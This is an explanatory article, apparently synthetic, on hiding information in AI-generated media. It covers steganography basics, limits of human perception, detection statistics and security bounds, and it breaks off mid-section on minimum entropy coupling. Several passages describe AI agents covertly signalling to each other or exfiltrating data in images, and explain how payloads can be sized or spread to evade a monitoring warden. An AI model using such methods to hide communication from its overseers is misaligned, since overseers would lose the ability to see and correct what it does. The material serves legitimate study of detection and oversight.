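# Hidden information in AI-generated images, audio and video that human reviewers cannot perceive

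## What does it mean to hide information in an image or a recording?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, so that only the intended receiver knows the message exists. The word comes from the Greek for "covered writing", and the practice is old. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) cites Herodotus's account of a warning that reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. Digital steganography slightly changes some of the many numbers that make up a picture, sound file or video, and a person does not notice the difference. The pictures, speech and video that AI models now produce in large quantities consist of the same kind of numbers, so they can carry hidden signals too. Such a signal may be a harmless label from the company that built the model, or a trade secret on its way to a competitor.

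### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories introduced the field's standard example in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden inspects every letter. If he notices that they are exchanging secrets, he stops the letters and puts both of them in solitary confinement. Encryption alone does not help them, because the warden would realize that a page of gibberish hides a secret. The sender has to write a letter that looks ordinary, such as one about the weather, but also contains the plan.

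Most of the subject's vocabulary follows from this story. A *cover* is an image, recording or video with nothing hidden in it, like the dull letter before the plan is hidden in it. The *payload* is the hidden message, which researchers measure in bits, and a *stego output* is an image, recording or video that contains a payload. The *key* is a secret that the sender and receiver share, and nobody can read the payload without it. *Steganalysis*, the warden's job, is detecting hidden messages with statistical tests or trained classifiers, and a *detector* is a program that does this.

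*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) defines a steganographic system as three algorithms. The survey is about text, but the definition fits any medium. KeyGen produces a key K. Embed takes K, a message m and the history H of what has already passed over the channel, and returns a stego object s. Extract takes K, s and H and returns m.

Researchers usually assume that the warden knows everything about the scheme except the key. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) applies it to synthetic speech. Under Anderson and Petitcolas's working definition, a scheme is secure if a warden without the key cannot tell stego objects from covers. This standard is demanding because a scheme fails if the warden can detect the payload, even if he cannot read any of it.

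A warden can also be passive, only reading the mail, or active, changing it before passing it on. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Someone who reviews an AI model's output can take either role, by inspecting files or by slightly altering every file before release. Altering every file is called *sanitisation*, and it doesn't require detecting hidden information.

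### Encryption, watermarks and adversarial perturbations

Several other techniques resemble steganography enough to be confused with it, but they differ in purpose and in who must be able to read the signal.

| Technique | Purpose | Who must be able to read the signal | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | To keep the content of a message secret, though anyone can see that a message exists | The holder of the key | An outsider reads the content |
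| Steganography | To keep the existence of a message secret | The receiver, with the key | An outsider can tell that something is there |
| Invisible watermark | To make an output recognisable later | The developer, or whoever has the developer's reading tool | Someone removes the mark or makes it useless |
| Adversarial perturbation | To make a machine-learning model err | Nobody; the target model only has to react | The model gives the right answer anyway |

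Watermarking and steganography use many of the same techniques but have different design priorities. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* that a watermark has to survive attempts to remove it, while a steganographic message has to escape notice. Statistical traces matter less for a watermark because everyone involved may know it is there. Steganography can also be combined with encryption. A careful sender encrypts the message before hiding it, so that anyone who finds the payload sees only random-looking bits.

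The subject also includes adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a model err. They are not strictly messages, but a human reviewer cannot see them and may be relying on the model they fool.

### What an image or sound file contains

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a full-colour PNG file, a common format defined by W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. At the usual depth of eight bits, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Three zeros make black and three 255s make white. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels therefore contains 3,145,728 numbers. PNG compression is lossless, so opening the file recovers every number exactly. A PNG file can also store text alongside the pixels, but this is a poor hiding place because any program can list or delete it.

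JPEG makes image files smaller by discarding information. The encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns that range from completely flat to finely rippled. It uses the discrete cosine transform to calculate the strength of each pattern, called a *coefficient*. It then divides each coefficient by a preset number and rounds the result. For example, a coefficient of −415 divided by 16 is about −25.94, which the file stores as −26. When the file is opened, the decoder multiplies −26 by 16 and gets −416. Finely rippled patterns generally have larger divisors, and many of their coefficients round to zero. This rounding destroys most messages hidden in the smallest details of pixel values, so hiding methods for JPEG files usually change the rounded coefficients instead.

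A sound recording is a long row of *samples*, each of which gives the height of the sound wave at one instant. The *sampling rate* is the number of samples per second. A compact disc has 44,100 samples per second in each channel, and each 16-bit sample can take 65,536 values. Engineers often look at sound as a *spectrogram*, a chart with time along one axis and frequency along the other, where brightness or colour shows the strength of each frequency at each moment. A video is a series of images, usually with a soundtrack, and information can be hidden in either.

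### Least-significant-bit replacement

The simplest way to hide data in an image changes only the last binary digit of each colour value. A computer stores a number from 0 to 255 as eight binary digits, and the last of these, the *least significant bit*, is worth just one. Suppose that three values in an image are 148, 201 and 90, and that the payload is the three bits 1, 0, 0. The sender sets each last digit to the matching payload bit:

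| Original value | In binary | Payload bit | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 10010100 | 1 | 149 |
| 201 | 11001001 | 0 | 200 |
| 90 | 01011010 | 0 | 90 |

The receiver recovers the message by reading the last digits. The value 90 already ended in the right digit, as about half of all values will when the payload looks random.

Although no colour value changes by more than one step in 255, the picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels could hold 3,145,728 bits, or 393,216 bytes, roughly a short novel in plain text. The hidden data can also be a picture. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) divides current image methods into those that hide text, as a string of bits, and those that hide a whole second picture inside the first.

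Researchers often state the payload in bits per pixel, the length of the message divided by the number of pixels. The novel comes to 3 bits per pixel. *Joint Lossless Compression and Steganography for Medical Images via Large Language Models* (2025), which tests hidden messages in medical scans, uses only 0.025 to 0.2. Payloads are kept this small because a message the eye cannot see may still be easy to detect. Anderson and Petitcolas call plain least-significant-bit hiding "trivial for an alert third party to detect and remove". Better versions use the key to choose which pixels carry the message, but almost any filter applied to the picture still changes many of the least significant bits.

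### How researchers measure hiding and detection

Three measures recur throughout the literature. The first concerns how much the picture changed. *Peak signal-to-noise ratio*, or PSNR, compares the stego image with its cover:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding values. The result is in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller change. Filling the last bit of every value in an image with a random-looking payload changes half of the values by one, so the MSE is 0.5 and the PSNR is about 51 decibels. That change is very small, but an alert warden can easily detect this method, so a high PSNR doesn't show that a payload is safe from a detector.

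*Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2020) describes the usual detector as a neural network that takes in an image and returns two scores adding up to one, one for "cover" and one for "stego". The image gets the label with the higher score. An operator can also set a stricter threshold, so that the detector flags only images with a very high stego score.

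The *false alarm rate* is the share of covers that the detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a service that checks a million clean images will send 10,000 of them to a reviewer. A stricter threshold lowers that number but causes the detector to miss more stego images.

Because the threshold is a choice, researchers also report the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the share of stego images detected against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen stego image gets a higher stego score than a randomly chosen cover, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Designers of hiding methods want a high PSNR and an AUC close to 0.5.

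### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of today's well-known image generators are or descend from *diffusion models*. To train one, engineers add random noise to pictures and teach a neural network to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the program starts with an array of random numbers, the *initial noise*, and the network removes a little of the estimated noise at each of several steps, often dozens, while the user's prompt guides the result. A *latent* diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the picture rather than on pixels. In the first public versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, a compressed array of 16,384 numbers represented a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 colour values. A second network, the *decoder*, expands the finished array into pixels.

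Many different images fit the prompt "a dog on a beach", and the initial noise largely determines which dog appears and where each wave breaks. People who request such a picture don't care which random numbers the program drew, so a sender can choose numbers that carry a message instead of editing the finished picture. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025) notes that a defender usually has no clean copy of such an image for comparison. For generated media, a cover is an ordinary output of the generator, so the warden has to judge whether a picture is typical of what that generator makes.

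### Who might hide something, and what for

The most obvious sender of a hidden message is the person using the generator. Anyone who controls the software can hide a message in a picture and post it where the receiver will find it.

The developer of an image generator may hide information in its images routinely. Guan and colleagues propose that image generators embed a signed identifier for the user's account in each picture when they create it. A separate classifier checks social platforms for harmful combinations of image and caption, and investigators decode the identifier only when the classifier finds one. A reviewer who finds a hidden signal in an AI image has therefore not necessarily found wrongdoing.

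An outside attacker may hide malicious code in images to get it past a company's security checks, a technique known as *stegomalware*. A model may also hide information without being asked. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) study language models that hide messages in text. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, they argue that models could do this without intending to deceive. If agents do better at their task by coordinating, and lose out only when someone catches them, then training rewards coordination that nobody sees. This argument isn't specific to text, but it doesn't show that any image model acts on the incentive.

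Coordination of this kind is one of three uses that people fear. For example, one AI agent might draw charts for a purchasing department while another, at a supplier, reads them and sets prices. The first agent could use a few hidden bits in each chart to tell the second how much it is prepared to pay, while the staff on both sides see a normal chart. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists such covert signalling among the risks of systems in which several agents work together.

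Data exfiltration, the smuggling of information out of an organisation, has a longer history, and the prisoners' problem came out of it. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons invented the story to interest academics in a question that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to verify arms control treaties by placing sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out whether the other's equipment could hide forbidden data in permitted transmissions. A company faces much the same question if it lets an AI system with access to its files send pictures outside the company.

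Manipulation targets the person or system that examines the output. Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI model to screen product photographs and passes only the doubtful ones to human staff. A seller of banned goods changes the pixel values of a photograph by a step or two each until the model rates it harmless. The staff would recognise the goods at once, but the model never sends them the photograph.

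## Why can people not see or hear it?

Image and sound files record differences much smaller than people can perceive. Psychologists have measured how large a change must be before people notice it, and their results give a rough idea of how much hidden data a file can hold.

### The limits of sight

The basic unit is the *just noticeable difference*, or JND, the smallest distortion that a random observer detects with a probability of 50% (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh et al., 2025, *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*). Experimenters often show people two versions of an image and ask which is better. One JND then corresponds to 75% correct answers, because half of the viewers see the difference and half of the rest guess correctly (Men, Lin et al., 2021, *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*). The threshold also depends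 on the screen, the viewing distance and the lighting, so a JND figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers report those conditions.

The visibility of a pattern depends on its contrast and on how fine it is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-and-dark stripe pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. *Contrast sensitivity* is one divided by the lowest contrast at which a person can detect the pattern. *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting* uses this formula for its relative size, where f is the number of cycles per degree:

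sensitivity = (0.31 + 0.69f) × e^(−0.29f)

Human sensitivity to contrast peaks for patterns of about 3 cycles per degree of visual angle. A pattern of 20 cycles per degree needs about 23 times as much contrast to be visible. Sensitivity also depends on brightness, colour, pattern size and the viewer's age. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into one model of contrast sensitivity.

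People also cannot see detail finer than a certain limit, whatever its contrast. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured this limit by moving a display towards and away from 18 observers. The average was 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. An ordinary desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 centimetres, shows about 40 pixels per degree, so most people could see a single black pixel on white. One-step changes therefore go unnoticed mainly because their contrast is so low. Vision is also sharp only near the point of gaze. Ten degrees away from it, the limit was 2.3 times lower for black-and-white patterns and nearly five times lower for colour.

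Texture also hides changes, an effect known as *masking*. A dog's fur can therefore hide larger changes than a clear sky. Mohammadi and colleagues note that compression errors are hard to see in highly textured regions and easier to see in smooth ones. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a target on a striped or patterned background with 40% contrast than on one with 15%.

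JPEG relies on the same limits. It rounds fine patterns more coarsely because people are less sensitive to them, and it usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk's measurements support halving the resolution for yellow-violet detail but not for red-green detail, because people see red-green detail almost as sharply as black and white.

### The limits of hearing

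Young adults hear frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 hertz, and the upper limit falls with age. The quietest sound they can detect depends on its frequency. Hearing is most sensitive between 3,000 and 4,000 hertz, where the threshold is slightly below 0 decibels on the usual scale for sound pressure. The threshold is close to 0 decibels at 1,000 hertz, about 25 at 100 hertz and nearly 80 at 20 hertz.

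Changes to the last bit of a 16-bit audio sample are inaudible at normal volume. Replacing the last bit of every sample with random data adds noise about 90 decibels weaker than the loudest tone the file can hold. If that tone plays at 80 decibels, the noise is about −10 decibels, which is below the threshold of hearing at every frequency.

Other sounds raise the threshold further. In *simultaneous masking*, a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, especially higher ones. For example, a narrow band of noise around 1,000 hertz at 60 decibels hides a tone at its center until the tone reaches about 57 decibels. *Temporal masking* hides quieter sounds during roughly the last 20 milliseconds before a loud sound starts and for up to about 200 milliseconds after it stops.

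An MP3 encoder splits a recording into frequency bands, estimates how much noise the music would mask in each band, and rounds the values in that band as coarsely as the estimate allows. This lets it reduce CD audio from 1,411,200 bits per second to 128,000, often with little audible loss. Rutgers' *Steganography & Watermarking* notes that people can use the same analysis to hide data in audio where listeners won't notice the distortion.

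### How many files look the same?

Suppose eight files look identical to a reviewer. If a sender and receiver have numbered them in advance, the sender can communicate three bits by choosing which file to send, because 2³ = 8. If N files look the same, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ N bits.

Least-significant-bit replacement stores one hidden bit in each colour value. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, can therefore hold 3,145,728 hidden bits at a PSNR of about 51 decibels.

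Nobody knows the exact number of images that a particular person would find identical. Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, instead count the images that reach a chosen PSNR. They treat an image with n colour values as a point in a space with n dimensions. All images with a PSNR of at least τ decibels then lie inside a ball around the original, and the radius of the ball is

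r = 255 × √n × 10^(−τ/20)

The number of possible images in the ball is roughly equal to its volume. At 51 decibels, the formula gives a capacity of about 1.55 bits per colour value for a mid-grey image, or 4.9 million bits at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Least-significant-bit replacement uses about two thirds of that. Pure black and pure white values can hold less data because they can change in only one direction, but Petrov and colleagues calculate that this reduces capacity by at most one bit per colour value.

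Most watermarks carry far less, typically 100 to 200 bits, partly because they have to survive cropping and compression. Petrov and colleagues argue that the design of current neural networks is another reason. They retrained Video Seal, a neural watermarking model, to mark a single grey image with no requirement that the mark survive editing. It failed to carry even 1,024 bits, while a method they designed by hand carried 456,509.

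The number of images that look the same to a person, N, limits only how much hidden data a person might miss, and a detector can detect a much smaller payload. Lossy compression reduces N because it turns many similar images into the same file. A perfect compressor would keep only one file for each picture a person could tell apart, leaving no room for this kind of hidden data. Generated images give a sender more choice because N then includes every picture that would pass as a normal response to the prompt, even if the pictures look quite different from each other.

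### Tests with human viewers

*Overview* (2010) defines hidden information as imperceptible if an average person cannot distinguish files that contain it from files that don't. Researchers could easily test this by showing people images with and without hidden information and counting how often they correctly identify which is which. A score of 50% would mean they were guessing. Few researchers seem to have published such a test, so there are no well-established rates of human detection.

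Many papers rely on the designers' own visual inspection. *IStego100K* (2019), a dataset of 100,000 covers and 100,000 stego images for training detectors, describes the two as very difficult to distinguish visually, based on a few examples. *SABMIS* (2021), which hides several pictures inside another, combines its designers' visual comparison with PSNR. *Steganography Security* (2018) excludes human perception from its analysis because it depends on subjective judgement.

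In a public survey of 242 people reported in *Coverless Video Steganography based on Maximum DC Coefficients* (2020), 58.7% considered sending a series of unrelated images highly suspicious, and respondents were less suspicious of a video. The survey measured suspicion about what someone sends, so it doesn't show whether anyone can see a payload.

PSNR is a poor substitute for a viewing test because it adds up the changes regardless of where they are. In the same image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, brightening a square of 100 by 100 pixels in a clear sky by seven levels in each colour gives a PSNR of about 51 decibels. A random payload in every last bit gives the same figure, but most people would see the square. The problem is even clearer in images that contain only black and white dots, because every changed dot switches completely from one colour to the other. *Large Capacity Data Hiding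 in Binary Image black and white mixed regions* (2025) reports 37.6 to 46.5 decibels for six such images. At 40 decibels, one dot in 10,000 has switched.

More advanced quality measures are also less reliable near the threshold. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that researchers usually calibrate them on a wide range of quality levels, and that their scores tend to level off when the differences are very small. The evidence that people miss one-step changes is strong because it comes from research on vision itself. A high PSNR is less trustworthy when a method makes larger changes or hides a whole second picture.

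### Can a subtle change influence what people choose?

An adversarial perturbation might affect people as well as machines. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They used ten neural networks to calculate perturbations that would make a machine misclassify an image, for example by labelling a cat as a dog. Participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen in a dim room and saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

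The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough for people to notice. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but removed its effect on the networks. Of the 35 participants who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls. In another condition, where neither label was right (for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog"), participants chose the label the perturbation favoured significantly more than half the time. With no time limit, however, people generally recognised the animal.

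In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report a first experiment with the same design and group sizes, so it is probably not an independent replication. They estimate that the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls, but acknowledge that such large changes may simply have covered important parts of the picture.

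Their later experiments used much smaller changes and set no time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 online participants saw two slightly different versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named object. In the most convincing experiment, the researchers altered one version towards one object and the other towards a second. Participants might have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, with no obviously right answer. When the researchers asked about the second object instead, the answers to the same pair changed, which makes it unlikely that people were just choosing the more distorted picture.

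| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| One version more like its true class, the other less, changes of 2 to 16 levels | 3 to 5 percentage points above chance |
| Perturbation against its mirror image, changes of 2 to 16 levels | 5 to 7 points above chance |
| Perturbations towards two different objects, changes of 2 to 16 levels | 5 to 7 points above chance |
| The same test with changes of at most 2 levels | People followed the perturbation in 52% of trials |
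| A neural network in the same test, at most 2 levels | 85.3% of trials |

The ranges in the first three rows are 95% confidence intervals. A change of at most two levels gives a PSNR of at least 42 decibels, so the weakest perturbations were small by the usual standard.

Researchers disagree about how similarly people and machines see adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess which label a machine would give such an image. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and came partly from superficial clues such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance. Many of the images in these studies were visibly strange, so the criticism applies less directly to the work of Veerabadran and colleagues,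 who used small changes and paired questions.

The results give little evidence that someone could secretly control a reviewer's decision. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants what a picture showed, the participants made few errors even with changes of 16 levels. A 52% result is also only two more choices per hundred than chance, in a test where the visible content gave no useful answer. A small bias could still matter if millions of people faced a nearly even choice. Both teams say such changes might make a politician look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this.

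### What viewing aids add

Tools can make small differences easier to see. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) describes a test that doubles the picture's size, doubles each pixel's difference from the original, and alternates the two versions every 100 milliseconds so that changed areas flicker. Men and colleagues collected over 1.7 million responses across seven kinds of distortion and found that such aids helped people distinguish images of similar quality.

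In those tests, all three aids worked by comparing the image with its original, which a reviewer of AI-generated images rarely has. A company that runs its own generator could save the prompt, settings and initial noise, recreate the image and subtract it from the one under review. This would reveal later edits if the software reproduced the image exactly. It would not reveal a message hidden in the choice of initial noise, because the recreated image would contain the same message.

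Increasing the contrast of a single image can reveal some hidden signals. It once revealed a signal that CycleGAN, a network that converts one kind of picture into another, had hidden in its output. A reviewer can also display only the last bit of each colour value. A random payload then shows up as static in a patch of pure white, where every last bit should be the same. In fur or grass, the last bits often look like static anyway, so the reviewer has to know which area and which bits to examine.

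Spectrograms can similarly reveal sounds that people cannot hear. A tone at 19,000 hertz is inaudible to many adults but appears as a clear line if the chart extends that high. A weak signal beside a loud note is harder to find because the note dominates that part of the chart. The reviewer can change the frequency range or the brightness scale, but without a clean recording to compare it with, they may still be unable to tell whether a faint mark is hidden data or part of the sound.

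## How much can be hidden before it can be detected?

A statistical test adds up evidence from every pixel, so it can detect a much smaller payload than a person can. The size of this difference depends mainly on how well the sender can imitate ordinary outputs.

### Cachin's measure of security

Imagine a list of every image that someone might send, with the probability of each. Mathematicians call this a probability distribution. Covers have one distribution and stego outputs have another, and the warden has to decide which of the two an image came from. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, proposed measuring a scheme's security by the difference between them. He used the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, also called relative entropy:

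D = Σ P_C(x) × log₂( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )

The sum runs over every possible image x. P_C(x) is the probability of x among covers, and P_S(x) is its probability among stego outputs. The divergence is measured in bits and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

The divergence limits every possible detector. A detector sorts images into two piles, flagged and unflagged, and sorting cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence between the sorted results is therefore also at most ε. Suppose that the detector never flags a cover, perhaps because its operator wants to protect innocent users. Covers then land in the unflagged pile with probability 1, and stego images land there with probability β, the chance of a miss. Only one term of the sum remains, 1 × log₂(1/β),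 so

log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, and therefore β ≥ 2^(−ε)

At a divergence of 0.1 bits, a detector with no false alarms misses at least 93% of stego images. At 1 bit it misses at least half, and at 10 bits at least about 0.1%. Allowing some false alarms helps only a little when the divergence is small. At 0.1 bits, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches at most about 10% of stego images.

Cachin warns that the result is only as reliable as the description of the covers. If prisoners normally exchanged strings of random digits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure, but no warden would let them exchange such strings.

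### A definition for wardens with limited computers

Cachin's bound holds even for a warden with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) introduced a definition of security based only on what a warden could compute in a reasonable time.

In the 2009 version of their paper, Hopper and colleagues describe the definition as a game. The warden faces a black box that produces either stego outputs or covers. As usual, he knows everything except the key, and here he may even choose the messages. After studying the outputs, he guesses which kind of box he has. His advantage is

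| P(he answers "stego" when the outputs are stego) − P(he answers "stego" when they are covers) |

If these probabilities are 53% and 50%, for example, the warden's advantage is 0.03. A scheme is secure if no warden with limited running time and queries has more than a negligible advantage.

A scheme can satisfy one of the two definitions but not the other. With a 256-bit key and a long message, a warden with unlimited time could try every key until one produced readable text. The divergence between stego outputs and covers may therefore be large, although no real computer could exploit it. Most modern proofs are computational. For example, *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) gives the warden the image generator, its settings and the prompts, but assumes that he cannot break the encryption.

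Hopper and colleagues also showed that, given standard cryptographic assumptions, secure hiding is possible in principle for any kind of cover the sender can sample. The sender keeps producing ordinary outputs until a keyed calculation on one of them gives the next part of the message. Matching one bit takes two attempts on average, eight bits take 256, and twenty take about a million, so each output can carry only a tiny payload.

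### The square root law

Most hiding methods change an existing file without knowing the exact distribution of covers, so they leave some statistical trace. For these methods, the secure payload grows roughly with the square root of the size of the cover. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, sets out a simple version of this *square root law*, with the following assumptions:

- The cover consists of n pixels, each of which is independently 0 or 1.
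- The payload occupies about m of them, chosen at random.
- An ordinary pixel is 1 with probability p, but a pixel that carries payload is 1 with a different probability, q.

If m grows faster than √n, some detector eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate. If m grows more slowly, even the best detector eventually does little better than guessing.

To see why, consider a detector that just counts the ones. Suppose a cover has a million pixels, p is 0.5 and q is 0.6. The expected count in a cover is 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. A payload that occupies 5,000 pixels raises the expected count by 5,000 × 0.1 = 500, which is one standard deviation. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would catch about 9% of images with this payload.

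In an image with four million pixels, the standard deviation only doubles, to 1,000, because random variations partly cancel out. The payload can occupy 10,000 pixels at the same risk of detection, which is twice as many as before but a smaller share of the image. If the sender kept the share constant and used 20,000 pixels, the shift would be two standard deviations and the detector would catch about 37% of such images.

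Cachin's measure leads to the same rule for all tests, not just counting ones. The payload changes the average probability of a one by (m/n) × (q − p). For small changes, the divergence per pixel is proportional to the square of this change, so the total divergence for n pixels is proportional to m²/n. This total stays constant if m doubles whenever n quadruples. In the example, it is about 0.72 bits for both image sizes, so a detector with no false alarms would miss at least 61% of the stego images.

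Real pixels are not independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the theorem to covers in which each element depends on the one before it. Ker conjectures that the law also holds for more realistic image models in which the influence of one pixel on others fades quickly with distance. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments with four detection methods on covers and payloads of various sizes, and the results closely agree with the law.

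The theorem also requires a long key, which Ker showed must grow at least in proportion to the number of payload locations. A sender with a short key can choose among relatively few sets of locations, and a warden with enough computing power could test them all.

The square root law limits the number of changes, but the number of bits can grow slightly faster because the receiver can learn from where the sender made the changes as well as from the new values. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives the limit as roughly √n × log n bits for √n changes. If n is the number of pixels, going from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to four times as many would therefore allow about 2.2 times the payload instead of twice.

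None of this gives a safe payload for a particular picture. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a smooth image is much less secure than a textured one of the same size, so the square root law can't simply be applied as a formula. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) similarly distinguishes the law as a useful rule of thumb from the theorem.

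### Choosing where to make changes

*Content-adaptive embedding* concentrates changes in the parts of an image where they are hard to detect. The sender scores each pixel by how easy a change there would be to detect. A coding method then finds a set of changes that encodes the message with a low total score. The receiver can decode the message without knowing the scores.

Texture hides changes from detection software as well as from people, but for a different reason. Many detectors predict each pixel from its neighbours. In a clear sky, the prediction may be within one brightness step of the true value, so a one-step change stands out. In fur, neighbouring pixels may differ by 20 steps, so a one-step change is hard to distinguish from the normal variation.

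*Fisher information* describes how quickly the divergence grows as the sender changes a larger share of the pixels. *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography* (Filler and Fridrich, 2009) showed that the two are equivalent measures of security for methods that change each element independently. If one cover source has a quarter of another's Fisher information, a sender can make twice as many changes in it at the same risk.

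A warden can also identify textured areas and concentrate on them. A sender who changes only the pixels where changes are hardest to detect makes that search easier, so it is generally better to spread some changes elsewhere. Adaptive embedding usually lets a sender hide more, but it still leaves a trace, and the square root law still limits how the payload grows with image size.

### Many images and pooled detection

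A sender can split a message across many images so that each one contains very little of it. The warden can respond with *pooled detection*, which tests many outputs from one source together. For N independent images, each with divergence ε, the total divergence is Nε. With no false alarms, the chance of missing the whole batch is at least 2^(−Nε). If ε is 0.01 bits, this minimum is 99.3% for one image but only about 0.1% for 1,000 images. Cachin shows that, with a fixed false alarm rate, the best test's chance of a miss falls at close to this rate over a long series.

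The next table assumes that a detector scores every image, the payload raises the average score by 0.1 standard deviations, and the warden adds up the scores. The false alarm rate for the whole batch is 1%.

| Images in the batch | Shift in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 9% |
| 400 | 2 | 37% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 95% |

The reason is the same as for a large image. The shifts add up in proportion to the number of images, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Ker reports that, under mild conditions, the total secure payload also follows the square root law. A sender with 100 images can make about ten times as many changes in total as a sender with one, which is about a tenth as many per image. An AI system that sends pictures every day would therefore have to keep reducing the payload per picture to keep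 its risk of detection from rising.

This is encouraging for a company that can collect everything a system sends, but a sender may put the whole message into a few images, which dilutes the evidence when the warden adds up all the scores. Looking for a few unusually high scores instead works less well against a sender who spreads the message evenly. Ker describes this as a game in which neither side has a single best fixed strategy, and in 2010 he considered good practical pooling methods an open problem.

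Pooling also magnifies the detector's mistakes. If clean images from a new generator score 0.1 standard deviations higher than the clean images the detector was trained on, a batch of 1,600 of them will set off a false alarm 95% of the time. To rely on a pooled result, the warden needs images from the same generator that are known to be clean.

### When the sender knows the distribution exactly

In the counting example, q differs from p. If the sender can make them equal, the payload causes no shift, so examining a larger image or batch doesn't help detection, and the square root law no longer applies. Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that perfectly secure hiding at a constant rate is possible when the elements of a cover are independent and have the same known distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extends such results to sources in which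 each element depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The payload per element in its construction approaches the source's *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to record which element occurred.

Suppose a program decides 1,000 details of a picture by tossing a fair virtual coin for each. A sender can replace the tosses with 1,000 bits of a well-encrypted message, which also look like fair coin tosses. With 4,000 details, the sender can hide 4,000 bits with no extra risk of detection. If the square root law applied, the sender could hide only about twice as much as with 1,000 details.

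*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) overstates the square root law by describing it as valid for any hiding method. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the different results mainly to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought nobody was likely to build a perfectly secure scheme for complex media, because neither the sender nor the detector knows the true distribution of photographs. An image generator's distribution may be just as complicated, but the sender has the program that produces it.

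### Minimum entropy coupling

Generators rarely give all their options equal probability. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) developed a method that works with any known probabilities. It uses a *coupling*, a table of joint probabilities that links possible messages to possible outputs without changing how often each message or output occurs.

Suppose that a generator is about to choose the value of a pixel, with a 70% chance of dark and a 30% chance of light. The sender wants to convey one encrypted bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This coupling does it:

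| Message bit | Dark | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

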